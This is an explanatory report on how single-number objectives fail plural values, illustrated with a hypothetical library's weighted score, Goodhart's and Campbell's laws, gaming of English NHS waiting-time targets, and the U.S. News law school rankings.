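# Specifying objectives for institutions and algorithms when values are plural

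## Objectives, proxies and plural values

An objective is a goal set for an institution or an algorithm, stated clearly enough that someone can judge whether it has been met. Governments, companies and software engineers often write objectives as a single number, such as a waiting time, a rank or a score. But people usually want several things from the same institution, and getting more of one can mean getting less of another. Economists, philosophers and students of public administration have long argued over how to write an objective in that situation, and engineers now face the same problem when they train chatbots or build systems that rank posts.

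A hypothetical town library has one building and a fixed budget. Some residents come to borrow books, and students come for a quiet table. The local-history room holds newspapers and photographs that exist nowhere else, and someone has to preserve them. On cold weekdays, the building is also one of the few places in town where a person with nowhere to go can sit for hours without buying anything. These purposes compete for floor space, staff time, money and sometimes quiet, as when a story hour for toddlers disturbs people at the study tables.

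Suppose the council decides to judge the library by loans alone. Loans are easy to count because the computer logs each one, and more loans tend to mean more reading. A librarian who wants a good report can replace study tables with shelves of bestsellers and films, spend the conservation budget on new stock, and remove the armchairs. She can do all this in good faith, and each step raises the number of loans. The people who lose out borrow little, so their loss hardly affects the count.

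### From counts to a score

A loan is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something people value but find harder to measure. Here it stands in for reading, or for whatever reading does for people. The council could respond to the trouble by counting more things. Say it has two plans for next year's money, and these yearly figures for each:

| | Now | Plan A: popular stock | Plan B: more tables, longer hours |
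|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100,000 | 130,000 | 95,000 |
| Hours of quiet study | 20,000 | 10,000 | 26,000 |
| Fragile items conserved | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Visits by people seeking shelter | 5,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Four rows of counts do not yet give a verdict. For that the council needs weights. A weight is the number that fixes how much one component counts in a combined score, and a weighted sum multiplies each count by its weight and adds the results:

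score = (w₁ × loans) + (w₂ × study hours) + (w₃ × items conserved) + (w₄ × shelter visits)

If a loan counts 1, an hour of study 2, a conserved item 50 and a shelter visit 4, the library's present score is 100,000 + 40,000 + 10,000 + 20,000 = 170,000. Plan A scores 163,000 and Plan B 189,000. This reverses the ranking on loans alone, which put Plan A first, doing nothing second and Plan B last. Counting only loans is the same formula with the other three weights set to zero, so a council that counts only loans to avoid setting weights has still set them.

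The ratio of two weights gives the implied trade-off, which is how much of one component the library can give up for one more unit of another without lowering its score. With the weights above, the library's score rises if it turns away one person who came in for warmth and lends five more books. Few councillors would endorse that trade-off, but every weighted sum implies one like it for each pair of components. Which plan wins also depends on these ratios. Lowering the weight of a study hour to 0.5 and of a shelter visit to 1 makes Plan A win by 142,000 to 126,000, though the facts about the library are the same.

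Sociologists call the underlying step commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of a common unit. In this example the unit is the loan, and an afternoon out of the cold counts as four loans in the score.

### Berlin and value pluralism

Whether that step makes sense depends partly on what values are like. A monist about value holds that all good things are good for the sake of one thing, such as human happiness. For a monist, setting the weights is a research problem, and the council should find out how much happiness an hour of study produces and how much an hour of shelter does. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values which do not reduce to one. Its best-known modern defender was Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas. His usual example was liberty and equality, which a society cannot have in full together because the weak do badly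 when the strong are entirely free.

Bourke (2011), in *The Politics of Incommensurability*, finds four claims in Berlin's writings: goods differ in kind, they can conflict, some are incommensurable, and they are in some sense objective. The last claim separates pluralism from the idea that values are a matter of taste. A pluralist about the library thinks that quiet study and shelter both really matter, that the building cannot maximize both, and that losing some of one is still a loss even when the gain in the other is worth it.

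Bourke accepts this position but concedes that no deductive proof of incommensurability exists, and he rests his case on the weight of the evidence. He also points out that Berlin's followers draw incompatible politics from the same premise. George Crowder and William Galston derive two different versions of liberalism from it, while John Gray derives an argument against liberalism. Bourke traces such failures to what he calls the priority problem, which arises from incommensurability itself. Roughly, a theorist who puts liberty first has ranked values that the theory leaves unranked. A council that values a shelter visit at four loans faces a similar problem, because pluralism may give it reason to think the weights are contestable but does not supply better ones.

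### Hard to measure, disputed, incommensurable

People often run three different complaints about numbers together.

One difficulty is that a value can be hard to measure. Nobody at the library door asks visitors whether they have a home, and a headcount shows little about how much a warm afternoon helped someone. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, observes that what is easy to measure is rarely the same as what is important. His example is the h-index, which rates scientists by how often others cite their papers and was shaped largely by the data that happened to be available. A careful survey of the library's visitors would reduce the measurement problem, which doesn't show that shelter and loans can't be compared on a common scale.

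Disagreement between people is a separate problem. Suppose one councillor would count a shelter visit as ten loans and her colleague would count it as half a loan. Each has definite weights, and either could use a weighted sum if deciding alone. A vote or a bargain might settle their disagreement, but better data will not. Manheim concludes that when a committee's members have incompatible goals, there may be no metric that correlates positively with all of those goals. For example, if half the council wants the reading room full in the evening and half wants it empty, no attendance target will serve both.

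Values are incommensurable when no common unit measures them without loss. This can be a problem even for a single person who has all the facts and no one to disagree with. If the librarian's values are incommensurable, she cannot say how many loans a restored newspaper is worth, because no such number exists. If a council mistakes this for a measurement problem and pays for a better survey, the survey will not answer the question.

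The librarian can still choose. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurable values from incomparable options, and *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, an online post about her work and the training of chatbots, repeats her illustration. Justice and mercy may share no scale, yet a state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's kindness in not writing a ticket. The librarian can likewise see that saving the town's only photographs of the 1953 flood is better than lending a thriller once more, without any exchange rate between them. Bourke similarly argues that the mark of practical reasoning is being able to explain one's choice, which people can do whether or not the goods are commensurable. Closer cases are harder, and for some of them Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better,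 worse and equal, which she calls parity.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

So far, this report has treated the library's figures as if they meant the same thing however the council used them. A separate body of thought concerns what happens to a measure once people use it to guide decisions, and its most famous idea began as a joke about monetary policy.

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleagues estimated how much money British households and firms would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the Bank used his equation as one argument for scrapping direct limits on lending, because if the demand for money was predictable, the Bank could control the quantity of money through interest rates instead. It removed the limits in 1971. Within a couple of years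 the equation for broad money, the measure the Bank had preferred as its main guide, had broken down, while the equation for a narrower measure remained stable. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of policy. Banks that were now free to compete bid so eagerly for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again, which increased the money supply without anyone spending more. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for whichever measure the central bank had chosen.

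At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart concluded that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his short history of the phrase, he describes it as a throwaway line based on only limited observation. The American economist Robert Lucas argued at about the same time that those under control change their behaviour. Goodhart adds that the controllers change theirs too, a point that later users of the phrase mostly omit. Authorities that have announced a target want to be seen to meet it, and may ignore manipulation of the result when they notice it.

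Most people now quote Goodhart's law in Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities. Strathern was following Hoskin (1996), who had written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that a measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

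According to Manheim, the American social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea before Goodhart. Campbell, who wrote about evaluating social programmes, argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana hired firms to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid the firms according to how much the children's test scores rose. The firms taught the answers to items on the final test. In another, police forces were under pressure to solve more crimes, and burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed.

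These three claims are distinct and need different evidence. Goodhart's is about prediction. A past correlation tends to stop holding when policy relies on it, whether or not anyone cheats. Strathern's is about evaluation, and she states it without qualification, whereas Goodhart described only a tendency. Campbell makes the effect a matter of degree and adds a second harm. In Texarkana, the test scores lost their meaning and the children also got worse teaching. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and neither his law nor Goodhart's began as a tested generalisation. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note how broadly others have since applied Goodhart's phrase, and they distinguish several mechanisms within it.

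Much of the damage comes from gaming, which means raising a number without improving what it was meant to track. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska found that British officials did this mainly by moving spending between categories rather than by fabricating figures. They reason that when no reward is attached to a category, its reported value should match its true value. Once a reward is attached, every change in the reported value mixes real change with new misreporting, and an outsider cannot tell how much of each there is. The town library could do the same by counting automatic renewals as new loans, which no rule forbids, without anyone reading more.

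Gaming would occur even in a library that existed only for lending. Plural values add a danger, because the easiest way to increase lending is often to take space and money from a purpose the council does not count. Manheim points out that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed a goal that was coherent and understood. He gives education as an example where the goal is neither. People want schooling to produce scholars, employable workers, informed citizens, curious minds and satisfied lives, and these aims often conflict.

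### Four ways for a number to fail plural values

The simplest failure is omission, where the score leaves out a value altogether, as the loan count leaves out the photographs in the local-history room. Omission is worse than it looks when people pursue the score hard, and there are theorems about when pursuing a partial measure leaves everyone worse off.

A score can also include a value but give it the wrong weight. If nearly everyone in town, on reflection, thinks an afternoon's shelter is worth several loans, but the formula counts it as half a loan, the council has made a mistake it can correct. Wrong weights are easy to miss because the value is on the list, so its defenders believe the score already accounts for it.

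Sometimes no correct weight exists. A librarian may be unable to say how many loans equal a restored newspaper even though she has overlooked nothing. Any figure she writes down is a decision, though it will look like a finding on the form. Adding or adjusting components will not solve this, but she can still say openly who chose the figure and why.

Finally, the number can change what people value. A librarian who took the job because she liked helping readers may, after ten years of monthly loan figures, come to care about the figures themselves. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. It can happen even if the formula's weights were right at the start. It is also the hardest of these failures to detect from inside, because the people who would need to notice the loss are those whose judgement has changed.

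### What numbers are good for

These problems are not a reason to abandon numbers. A city council with no data on its dozen branch libraries would judge them by reputation, their managers' eloquence and personal connections. Even crude counts would let it see that the branch in the poorest district opens for half as many hours as the others, a fact that the people affected may have lacked the standing to press. A published formula also makes it harder to favour the chairman's local branch when deciding which one gets a new roof. Manheim criticises metrics but also credits them with real improvements in medicine, education and business.

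In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that public bodies in particular adopt numbers mostly because of outside pressure, rather than to borrow the prestige of science. Officials with secure authority prefer to rely on their own expert judgement. They turn to fixed rules of calculation when suspicious outsiders can accuse them of bias, because a number that anyone could have computed by the same rule is a defence against that charge. On this account, quantification suits a democracy that does not trust its officials very much, and it has some merit because the distrust is often deserved.

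A strict score protects against abuse by removing discretion, but discretion also has good uses. The score stops a branch manager from doing favours for her friends, but it also penalises her for keeping the doors open an extra hour on a freezing night, unless the formula allows for it.

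## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) treats people in the United Kingdom without charging them at the point of care, and it rations planned care largely by making them wait. In the early 1990s some patients waited more than two years for an operation. From 2000 the government in England set limits on waits, published each hospital's record against them and put the jobs of failing managers at risk. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had recently taken charge of their own health services, did not adopt these penalties. Researchers could therefore compare England with its neighbours, which is rarely possible with national policies.

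### The limits and the penalties

From December 2004, emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the share to 95% in November 2010. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The maximum wait for planned surgery was 18 months in March 2001 and fell by three months a year to six months in March 2005. According to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, it fell again to 18 weeks in 2008.

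The penalties worked through a score. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each trust, an NHS organisation that runs hospitals or ambulances, between zero and three stars a year. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, count about 50 targets and indicators behind the stars, but a handful of "key targets" mattered most. For example, in 2004–05 an ambulance service that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time received six penalty points, which alone was enough for zero stars. A service that reached between 65% and 74% received two points. Services received no credit for reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes.

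Managers had good reason to care about the targets. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) recounts that the health secretary called the twelve zero-star hospitals of 2001 the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At one zero-star hospital, nurses asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. By 2011–12 there were also fines, and a hospital that missed the four-hour target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, roughly twice what it earned from treating an average patient.

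### What speed stood for

Waiting is bad in itself for someone in pain, but the limits were also proxies for other things, such as survival in the case of the eight-minute limit. The government claimed that meeting this limit could save up to 1,800 people under 75 with acute heart attacks each year. Bevan and Hamblin find some support for this in a Scottish study of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Of the patients whom ambulance crews saw within 14 minutes, 6% lived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that reaching them in eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%.

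In that study, a quicker response is better at every point, so eight minutes has no special significance. A pass-or-fail limit discards this information. Ambulance staff told inspectors that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure. Under the same rule, arriving in 7.59 minutes counted as a success even if the patient died.

Speed also competed with clinical urgency. When the same time limit applies to every patient, staff have a reason to attend to someone with a minor injury who is close to the limit before a sicker patient who has just arrived. The limit can also override the judgement of a doctor who would rather watch a patient for another hour before deciding whether to admit them, and the patient's safety may depend on that hour. The targets also raised a question of fairness between places, because an ambulance service can reach more calls within eight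 minutes by moving vehicles from the countryside into towns, as several services allegedly did.

Concern for patients' dignity gave reasons both for and against the targets. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) quotes a nurse who remembered patients lying on trolleys for 12 hours before the targets, and a medical student who complained that staff now knew patients by how long they had been in the department and that managers began to appear as a stay approached three and a half hours.

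Bevan and Hood describe the official reasoning as synecdoche, taking a part to stand for the whole. This reasoning assumes that whatever the targets omit either matters little or rises and falls with what they include. Neither assumption was safe for clinical quality. Hospitals had few usable measures of how well treatment worked, and a study of adult critical care found no relationship between the quality of that care and a hospital's star rating. In the 1990s, many children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which became a national scandal. Bevan and Hood conclude that such deaths would not have damaged the hospital's star rating.

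### How inspectors and auditors found the gaming

The Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found while reviewing one ambulance service that staff had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. It then examined the records of every service in England. Journeys vary in length, so the number of calls should fall unevenly as the recorded time increases, with no break at eight minutes. About a third of services had such a break in their records, and one had a tall spike at exactly eight minutes.

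Where the break was clear, the inspectors tested it. They fitted a trend to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict how many should fall between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the actual number. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number lay outside the 95% prediction interval. They also found a similar-looking pattern with an innocent cause. One service had spikes at every whole minute because its staff entered many of the times by hand and rounded them.

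This pile-up is a threshold effect, in which setting a pass mark causes results to cluster around it. One cause is falsified records. Another is that organisations already above the mark have no reason to stay far above it, and Bevan and Hood found ambulance services that aimed to reach 75% but not exceed it. The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011) is consistent with that. In 2009–10 every service in England reached between 70.8% and 78.3% of category A calls in time, whereas nine years earlier the range was 42% to 87%. But mergers had left fewer, larger services by 2009–10, which would have narrowed the range anyway.

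Relabelling of calls was harder to prove. Control room staff could put an incident in category A only if they expected an ambulance to arrive within eight minutes, or they could change the category afterwards. Staff at many trusts alleged that this happened. The share of emergency calls in category A ranged from under 10% in some services to over 50% in others, which looked suspicious, but local differences in definition could also explain the range. The inspectorate found hard evidence in only one service. In 2006 whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, and a subsequent audit found that six of the 31 ambulance trusts had recorded response times inaccurately. Some of the six had recategorised calls after the job was done.

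Hospitals also held patients outside in ambulances until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. This delay would not appear in any hospital's figures because it happened before the patient came through the door, but inspectors learned of it by visiting. The practice helped hospitals meet their own target, but the ambulance service could not send the queuing vehicles to other calls. Bevan and Hood cite a report of a death in such circumstances.

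In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had left within that time. Some of the gap may be due to faulty memory. Doctors also told the British Medical Association, their trade union, that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. The figures for that period could therefore be accurate but unrepresentative of normal performance.

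The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their surgery waiting-list records, affecting nearly 6,000 patients. Four of the trusts had identified the problem themselves, and the other cases emerged after pressure from outsiders. Spot checks at 41 trusts the following year found deliberate misreporting at three. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so these counts cannot show how common gaming was, but it did continue after detection. Control-room staff at Wiltshire's ambulance service altered nearly 600 category A response times between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors had named the service among the worst offenders.

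### England compared with Scotland

Some of the reported improvement was probably still real. Before ambulance services received stars, three met the eight-minute target. By 2004–05, 26 out of 31 did, while Wales and Scotland still reached fewer than 60% of urgent calls within eight minutes. The inspectorate estimated that altering recorded times added at most 6 percentage points to a service's result, while reported gains were as high as 20 points. That estimate does not cover relabelled calls or clocks that started late, so part of the remaining gain is still doubtful. Over the same years, services made almost no progress in reaching less urgent calls, which had no target, within eight minutes.

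For planned surgery there is a more careful test. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the shares of the waiting list that had waited more than six, nine and twelve months in England and Scotland, before and after England's policy began. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

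effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique, and any permanent difference between them. Two of their three sources of data gave very similar results:

| Patients waiting more than | Fall in England relative to Scotland, in percentage points | Size of the fall compared with June 1997 |
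|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 6 | about 20% |
| 9 months | about 4 | about 35% |
| 12 months | 2 to 3 | about 60% |

The remaining source gave larger effects, of about 9 points for waits over six months.

The main threat to this comparison is that England and Scotland counted waiting differently. Scotland's published figures left out patients who had deferred treatment or whom doctors considered a low priority, and in December 2002 these patients made up 28% of everyone waiting. English figures kept most such patients but often reset their waiting times to zero. Propper and colleagues therefore ran the analysis on Scottish lists with and without the excluded patients, and again on hospital discharge records, which measure the full wait from the decision to admit. The effect appears in all three analyses. The discharge records matter most for the question of gaming, because neither government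 used them to judge whether hospitals had met the targets, so nobody gained by altering them.

Health spending also rose, perhaps faster in England, which could explain some of the difference. When the researchers controlled for spending, staff numbers and mortality in turn, the estimates generally shrank but still favoured England. The method also assumes that waits in both countries would have moved in parallel without the policy. In two of the three sources, long waits in Scotland rose in 2001 and 2002, so some of the measured benefit comes from Scotland getting worse. If England would have avoided that deterioration anyway, the estimates are too high.

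The study cannot separate the targets from the threats to managers' jobs, because England introduced them together. The researchers also acknowledge that their data could not reveal harm elsewhere in the hospital. Even so, the finding that long waits fell is well supported and hard to attribute to falsified lists alone.

### The four-hour limit and deaths

No such comparison was possible for emergency departments, because every English hospital came under the rule at once and nobody had systematically recorded waits beforehand. Gruber and his colleagues instead used the threshold effect itself as evidence. In records of 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013, they found a large spike in departures just before four hours.

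To estimate how long patients would have stayed without the limit, they fitted a smooth curve to stays of under three hours and over 400 minutes, which they assumed the limit did not affect, and extended it across the range in between. The difference between the curve and the actual numbers gives the number of patients whom staff had moved forward. The average stay fell by 21 minutes within the affected range, and by 59 minutes for patients who would otherwise have stayed more than four hours.

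Comparing death rates requires an adjustment, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. If staff hurry some of them through, the group leaving before four hours becomes sicker on average, even when the hurrying does no harm. Gruber and colleagues calculated the death rate that this change in the mix of patients would produce on its own, and compared it with the actual rate. The death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower than predicted, a reduction of 14%. After a year the reduction was about 3%. Gruber and colleagues kept both the 21 minutes and the 14% in the version they published in 2023.

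The limit also distorted decisions about admission. The probability of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%, and the extra patients received so little further treatment that many seem to have been admitted to meet the limit. Payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. Counting this cost, and assuming the lives saved lasted only a year, the researchers estimated that each year of life cost about $43,000, slightly above the range that British health officials normally accept.

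Two patterns suggest that shorter waits saved lives, though the extra admissions may explain the fall in deaths instead. Deaths fell most in the diagnosis groups whose waits fell most, although these groups did not have more extra admissions than others. On days when the wards were full, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, yet deaths fell by about the same amount. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, the researchers accept that this part of the evidence is not causal.

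The most serious threat to the main result is selection. If staff had hurried through the patients most likely to survive anyway, the method would wrongly attribute their survival to the limit. The researchers applied the same calculation to things a hospital cannot change, such as a patient's age and whether they came by ambulance, and found no significant difference. The hurried patients did have a slightly worse record of previous illness, which would make the estimated benefit too low. The assumption about short stays is harder to check. If doctors took time from people who would have left within three hours, the estimate would miss any harm to them. The researchers found no sign of such a shift in priorities during busy periods, but the data do not record what individual doctors were doing.

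The estimate also describes only what would happen if the limit were removed and hospitals kept the staff, money and computer systems they had acquired. It does not show whether England was right to introduce the policy.

The spike in these data has a different meaning from the one in the ambulance records. Gruber and colleagues checked the final digits of the recorded times, which should be evenly spread if nobody tampers with them, and concluded that hospitals had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of stays. Admissions and costs also jumped near four hours, which would not happen if clerks were only changing times. A cluster of times just inside a limit is a reason to investigate, but it may result from people working faster.

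### Changes to the targets since 2010

Ambulance services were tempted to falsify their response times, and trying to meet the eight-minute target was also expensive. Services often sent several vehicles to one incident, and Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, blamed the emphasis on response times for millions of unnecessary journeys, according to Public Finance's *Millions of wasted ambulance journeys made to hit targets*. From April 2011 the target became one of a range of indicators meant to give more weight to patient outcomes. The National Audit Office supported the change but warned that hospitals would have to share their data with ambulance services for outcomes to be measured.

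A later redesign gave call handlers more time to assess calls that were unlikely to be life-threatening. It also set some targets that span organisations, as Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes. For example, 90% of stroke patients should have a first brain scan or clot-dissolving treatment within 180 minutes of the emergency call. An ambulance service cannot meet this target by arriving quickly and then queuing outside a hospital, and the hospital has less to gain from keeping ambulances waiting.

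In 2022 NHS England, which ran the English service, planned to abolish the four-hour limit. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, argued against this, citing research that used the complete official records of English emergency departments. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* gives the main figure, one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival. Patients who wait that long may differ from others in ways the records don't show, so this figure is weaker evidence of causation than the comparison around four hours, though it supports the same conclusion.

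The limit remains in place, although ministers have since set interim goals below 95%. In September 2025 NHS England resumed ranking hospitals publicly, with league tables that combine waiting times with measures of safety, finance and other aspects of performance.

### Patients whom the targets did not count

The best-known evidence against the targets comes from Stafford Hospital, where between 2005 and 2009 staff left some patients in soiled bedding, without help to eat and with water out of reach. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire trust, concluded in 2013 that the neglect occurred partly because the trust had given acceptable care less priority than national waiting targets, a balanced budget and foundation trust status, which brought more independence from ministers.

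Francis examined a trust that had come to public attention because its care had failed, and found that it was under several pressures at once. His inquiry is good evidence that targets can contribute to neglect. But it had no comparison group, so it cannot be used to estimate how the targets affected care in the average English hospital, where managers faced the same limits.

A major hospital met a target for first-appointment waiting times at its eye clinic by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. It could do this without falsifying any records. A parliamentary committee, cited by Bevan and Hood, reported that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The evidence came from staff reports of clinical incidents, and the true number is probably higher.

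Neither the four-hour limit in emergency departments nor the limit on waits for first eye appointments measured what happened to patients afterwards. The four-hour limit encouraged quicker decisions, which seem to have kept some very sick people alive. The eye clinic saw new patients sooner by taking appointment time from people it was already treating.

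## Law school rankings and the values of those they rank

English hospital managers could lose their jobs for missing waiting-time targets. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* could not dismiss anyone at an American law school, yet its ranking led many schools to change how they spent money and chose students. U.S. News first ranked law schools in 1987 and has done so every year since 1990. In *Fear of Falling*, the sociologists Sauder and Espeland (2007) attribute part of the ranking's influence to the number of schools it covered. In other professions the magazine ranked only the top 25 or 50 schools, but from 1992 it ranked every law school accredited by the American Bar Association (ABA), so none of them could stay out of the comparison.

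### How the formula makes one position

U.S. News standardises each component, weights it, adds the results and rescales the total so that the top school scores 100. Standardising usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely schools differ:

score = sum of [weight × (school's figure − average figure) ÷ standard deviation]

The weights have changed a great deal. Sauder and Espeland give those for 2005, and Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026) gives the current ones:

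| Component | Weight in 2005 (%) | Weight in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among legal academics | 25 | 12.5 |
| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15 | 12.5 |
| Entrance test scores | 12.5 | 5 |
| Undergraduate grades | 10 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 2.5 | 1 |
| Graduates' employment | 18 | 33 |
| Passing the bar exam | 2 | 25 |
| Student–faculty ratio | 3 | 5 |
| Spending per student | 11.25 | none |
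| Library | 0.75 | 2 |

(Sauder and Espeland print 3% for the bar exam, but they also give it as a tenth of a 20% category, which makes 2%.)

TaxProf Blog (2026) reports that U.S. News calls the student–faculty ratio a proxy for the attention students may get from their teachers. In 2005, a school whose ratio worsened by one standard deviation could make up the loss by raising entrance scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With the 2026 weights, it would have to raise them by a full standard deviation, so the implied value of a teacher's attention, measured in entrance scores, has roughly quadrupled.

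Spivey Consulting's *How does U.S. News actually rank law schools?* warns applicants that standardising makes a component's real influence differ from its published weight. Sauder and Espeland cite a 1998 analysis by Klein and Hamilton in which the entering class's median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) explained 90% of the differences in rank, although its official weight was about an eighth. One likely reason is that schools with high-scoring students also tend to do well on reputation and employment. Small changes in other components could still move a school several places where many schools had nearly equal overall scores.

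### The boycott and the new weights

In 2022 and 2023, many law schools boycotted the U.S. News ranking by refusing to provide their data. Dental schools had already organised a successful boycott of the dental school ranking. Law schools that refused in the ranking's early years had less success, because the magazine estimated the missing figures, nearly always too low, and ranked the schools anyway.

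The changes that followed gave far more weight to what happens to graduates. Passing the bar exam counted for 3% of the score just before the boycott, according to Above the Law's *Changes To U.S. News Law School Rankings Methodology* (2022), and now counts for 25%. Bar passage and employment together make up 58%. Schools must report these outcomes to the ABA every year, so they can no longer withhold the most important figures by refusing to cooperate with the magazine. For the 2026 edition, 157 of almost 200 schools responded to U.S. News, according to FindLaw.

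Employment is closer to what students want from a law degree than the number of books in the library, but measuring it also requires value judgements. U.S. News gives a school full credit for a graduate in a full-time, long-term fellowship that the school pays for, if the role requires bar passage or a law degree. This lets a rich school improve its score by funding jobs for its own graduates, though such fellowships may also support public-interest work that pays badly. U.S. News does not disclose the weights it gives to 45 types of job.

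Positions became unstable too. Tobin (2024), in *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings*, points out that at least two schools rose 28 places in one year and another fell 37, though their teaching had probably changed little. U.S. News now averages employment over two graduating classes, which should reduce such swings. Academics' opinions have not followed the new order closely. TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026) lists Berkeley as joint fifth for reputation among academics and joint sixteenth overall.

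### Aims with no component

In 2005, 173 of the 181 deans of accredited law schools signed a letter condemning the U.S. News ranking. They listed things it did not measure, including the quality and accessibility of teachers, the diversity of staff and students, the size of first-year classes and the cost of the degree. U.S. News could add some of these to its formula.

Differences of mission are harder to add to a ranking. Some law schools exist to admit people whom other schools would reject, while others serve a religious tradition or train lawyers for poor communities. A school that takes chances on applicants with weak records differs in kind from one that trains legal scholars. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) describes how commensuration turns such differences into quantities. The U.S. News list shows the difference between these two schools only as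 the number of places one ranks above the other. Adding a component for public service would not solve this, because the ranking would still apply the same weights to both schools, and weights that suit one mission are wrong for the other.

### Money, admissions and scholarships

Sauder and Espeland based their report on 140 long interviews with people in legal education, including 37 current or former deans. The interviewees came from 70 schools, ranging from the highest-ranked to the lowest. The researchers also visited seven schools to compare the accounts of staff in different jobs. They spoke briefly to 93 prospective students and interviewed 30 business school administrators for comparison.

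Reputation had the largest weight, so schools advertised to the academics and lawyers who filled in the survey. One dean had inherited a promotional magazine that cost more than $100,000 a year and required a full-time employee. The dean considered this modest by the standards of other schools. Many deans threw away the brochures they received but kept sending their own. Some feared that even one respondent who had heard nothing about their school would mark it down, and others wanted alumni to see them doing something.

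Entrance scores were easier to influence. Admissions staff described moving scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high LSAT scores, and four admissions deans at a recruitment fair agreed that merit awards had almost entirely replaced need-based ones. Some schools gave up tuition income by admitting fewer students to raise their median score. Administrators also felt forced to choose between a higher median and a more diverse class, because students from non-traditional backgrounds tend to score lower.

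These accounts are detailed and come from schools of every rank, but they have weaknesses as evidence of what the ranking caused. Nearly all the interviewees disliked the ranking, even though the researchers sought out people who favoured it. An administrator may also find it easier to blame a magazine than to defend an unpopular scholarship policy. The report's evidence for the shift in scholarships comes from interviews, so it does not establish how much money shifted nationally, or how much would have shifted anyway as schools competed for strong students.

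Business schools are a useful comparison because several publications rank them. Their deans also reported gaming the rankings and diverting money, but said that a small fall in any one ranking mattered less because the rankings conflicted.

### How applicants' reasoning changed

Admissions officers used to encourage applicants to look for a school that fitted their interests. They told the researchers that applicants now asked about rank instead, and that some chose a slightly higher-ranked school over one that suited them better.

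Application figures support part of this. Sauder and Espeland combined rankings from 1993 to 2003 with admissions data from 1996 to 2003. They used a fixed-effects model, which removes permanent differences between schools by comparing each school with itself over time. Within the top 50, a rise of one place brought an average of 19 more applications. The figures show that applicants responded to rank, but not why they did so.

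### Nguyen's account of value capture

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, argues that for many applicants the ranking replaced their own deliberation about what they wanted from law school. On his definition, value capture happens when:

1. a person has values that are rich and subtle, or is still forming them;
2. her surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit and usually simplified version of some value;
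3. she lets that version, unmodified, dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

Value capture concerns a measure's effect on the person using it, whereas Goodhart's law concerns what happens to the measure itself. A person can take a ranking into account without being captured by it. Nguyen imagines an applicant who wants to work for immigration reform and knows that a famous school would give her influence. She chooses a somewhat lower-ranked school that offers better training in activism, so she is still guided by her own aim. A person can also be captured without any change in her stated values. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth while judging each of her papers by how often others cite it.

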